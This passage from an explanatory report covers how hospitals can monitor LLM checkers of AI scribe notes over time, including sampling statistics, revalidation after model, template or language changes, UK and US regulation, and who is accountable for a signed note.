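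A hospital should also keep a sample of unfiltered drafts to measure how many errors the checker removes. The finished notes show only the risk that remains. In the example, the checker removed 80 errors, but it would look useless if tested on the finished notes because it would catch none of the 20 errors left in them.

Small regular samples can reveal large changes. Suppose clinicians label 50 random finished notes each month and investigate if four or more are faulty. If the true rate of faulty notes were 2%, this would trigger a needless investigation about once every 55 months. If the rate rose to 10%, they would have about a three-in-four chance of noticing in the first month. But they would notice a rise to 4% in only about one month in seven, so the hospital should also add up the results over several months.

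### Changes that call for a new test

A newer version of a model can be a worse checker. Pakull and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-235B with the same instructions. The version without extended reasoning caught 90% of clinical errors, while the reasoning version caught 62%. The reasoning version's flags were more often right, so a hospital that tracked only false alarms might have thought the change was an improvement.

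Stanford has a good safeguard for its automated tasks, such as screening patients for transfer. Shah and colleagues keep a set of clinician-labelled cases for each task and rerun it whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the model. They also periodically extract some of the same patients' data again, which can reveal a failure in retrieving the record or a change in how staff document care.

Monitoring depends on knowing when the scribe or the checker has changed. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version identifier from any of the three scribes they tested. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to give version numbers and advance notice of updates for both the scribe and the checker.

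Under NHS England's plan for replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its summariser, the team runs both models on two weeks of synthetic notes and compares their scores. One measure uses clinician-written questions about facts a good summary should contain. A model answers each question once from the notes and once from the summary, and a mismatch between the answers suggests that the summary has lost or distorted something.

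The plan accepts the new model only if no score is significantly worse and a brief clinical review finds no safety concerns. A non-inferiority margin fixed in advance would be a stronger test. The case study also warns that many minor updates can add up to a major change. Comparing each version with both the previous version and the one the team originally validated would help catch this.

Other changes can matter as much as a new model:

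- **Note template.** TORTUS users can customise their templates, and there are hundreds of them. The company left template type out of its analysis because testing each one would have required a huge sample. A hospital can test its most common templates and repeat the test when one changes substantially.
- **Specialty and setting.** Two of the three scribes in the census recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A checker that a hospital has validated only in face-to-face clinics may never have met this error.
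- **Language.** Pakull and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges are less consistent outside English. NHS England also tells organisations to confirm that a scribe works for people with different accents, since a transcription error can mislead both the scribe and the checker.

The share of notes that the checker flags can give an early warning of such changes. If the checker's sensitivity and specificity are known, the share of faulty notes is:

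(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, the checker flagged 10% of notes, which implies that 5.8% were faulty, the same as the estimate from the weighted sample. Suppose the flagged share rises to 13% after a template change. If the checker works as before, the share of faulty notes has risen to 10.6%. But the new layout may instead have lowered the checker's specificity from 93.6% to 90.4%, with no change in the share of faulty notes. Telling which has happened requires new human labels.

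Errors in the record itself are harder to detect. Suppose a doctor signs the note with the false aspirin allergy from the chest-pain consultation. A later discharge letter repeats the allergy, and a checker that uses the record as its source finds support for it. If another doctor correctly writes that the patient has no drug allergies, the checker may flag the true statement as a contradiction. For a small part of each sample, reviewers should therefore check critical facts against sources outside the record, such as the patient or the pharmacy. They should label errors in the record separately, because replacing the checker wouldn't fix them.

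### What regulators and health services require

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, published in October 2025, examines an LLM judge that Philips used to score radiology impressions. Two radiologists reviewed the judge's scores for 70 impressions. They agreed with 75% of its accuracy scores, 78% of its scores for groundedness (whether the impression is based on the findings) and 65% of its completeness scores.

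The judge counted omissions against groundedness, while the radiologists counted them against completeness. It also tended to give high scores, such as 9 out of 10, and scored impressions higher if they included recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery. Philips concluded that the judge showed promise but needed clearer definitions and further work. The test was small, and the radiologists' scores agreed only fairly well with each other.

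The Phase 2 programme report recommends combining checks before release with monitoring in real use, and basing thresholds on clinical importance as well as statistical significance. But the MHRA says the report is not formal guidance. No independent body reviews how TORTUS's maker monitors errors, because TORTUS is a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, which the maker certifies itself. Predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer agree future updates in advance, apply only to devices that such a body oversees.

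Under NHS England's guidance on scribes, suppliers on its national register must have at least Class I registration. NHS England considers that a product that summarises with generative AI would probably count as a medical device. A device's manufacturer has a legal duty to monitor it after release. The organisation using the device must also audit notes, review incidents, and collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It should report concerns about the device to the MHRA.

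Being on the register isn't evidence that a scribe is accurate, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only makes preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. The guidance sets no minimum sensitivity for a checker, so a hospital has to choose one and justify it.

The US position is less clear. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some health software from the definition of a medical device, including certain software that supports clinicians' decisions and lets them independently review the basis for its advice. A checker that shows a doubtful passage beside its source seems more likely to qualify than one that deletes text without showing the clinician, but whether either qualifies depends on its intended use. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance that includes monitoring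 AI tools in use.

Many US hospitals may never validate the AI tools they use. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) reports that 70% to 80% of AI deployments are features that come switched on with the electronic record system, so they don't go through a separate purchasing review. It also reports almost no systematic evaluation of hallucinations and omissions across the five most widely used vendors. IdemLabs is an audit firm and benefits if hospitals decide they need more audits, so these figures warrant some caution.

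### Who is responsible for a signed note

In England, the person who uses an AI scribe is accountable for the note, even if a checker has passed it. If the checker misses a false allergy and the doctor signs the note without reading it, the doctor can't use the checker's verdict as an excuse. NHS England tells professionals to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it.

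Accountability for the note is different from liability for harm. NHS England describes liability for AI products as largely uncharted, with little case law. NHS organisations can't delegate their duty of care to patients, so they may have to pay a claim if nobody can show that another party is liable, or if the supplier's insurance is inadequate. NHS England advises them to involve lawyers before buying and to set out the supplier's responsibilities in the contract. A contract for a checker should also specify who sets the threshold, who pays for the human-labelled samples, and who can switch the checker off when its results get worse.
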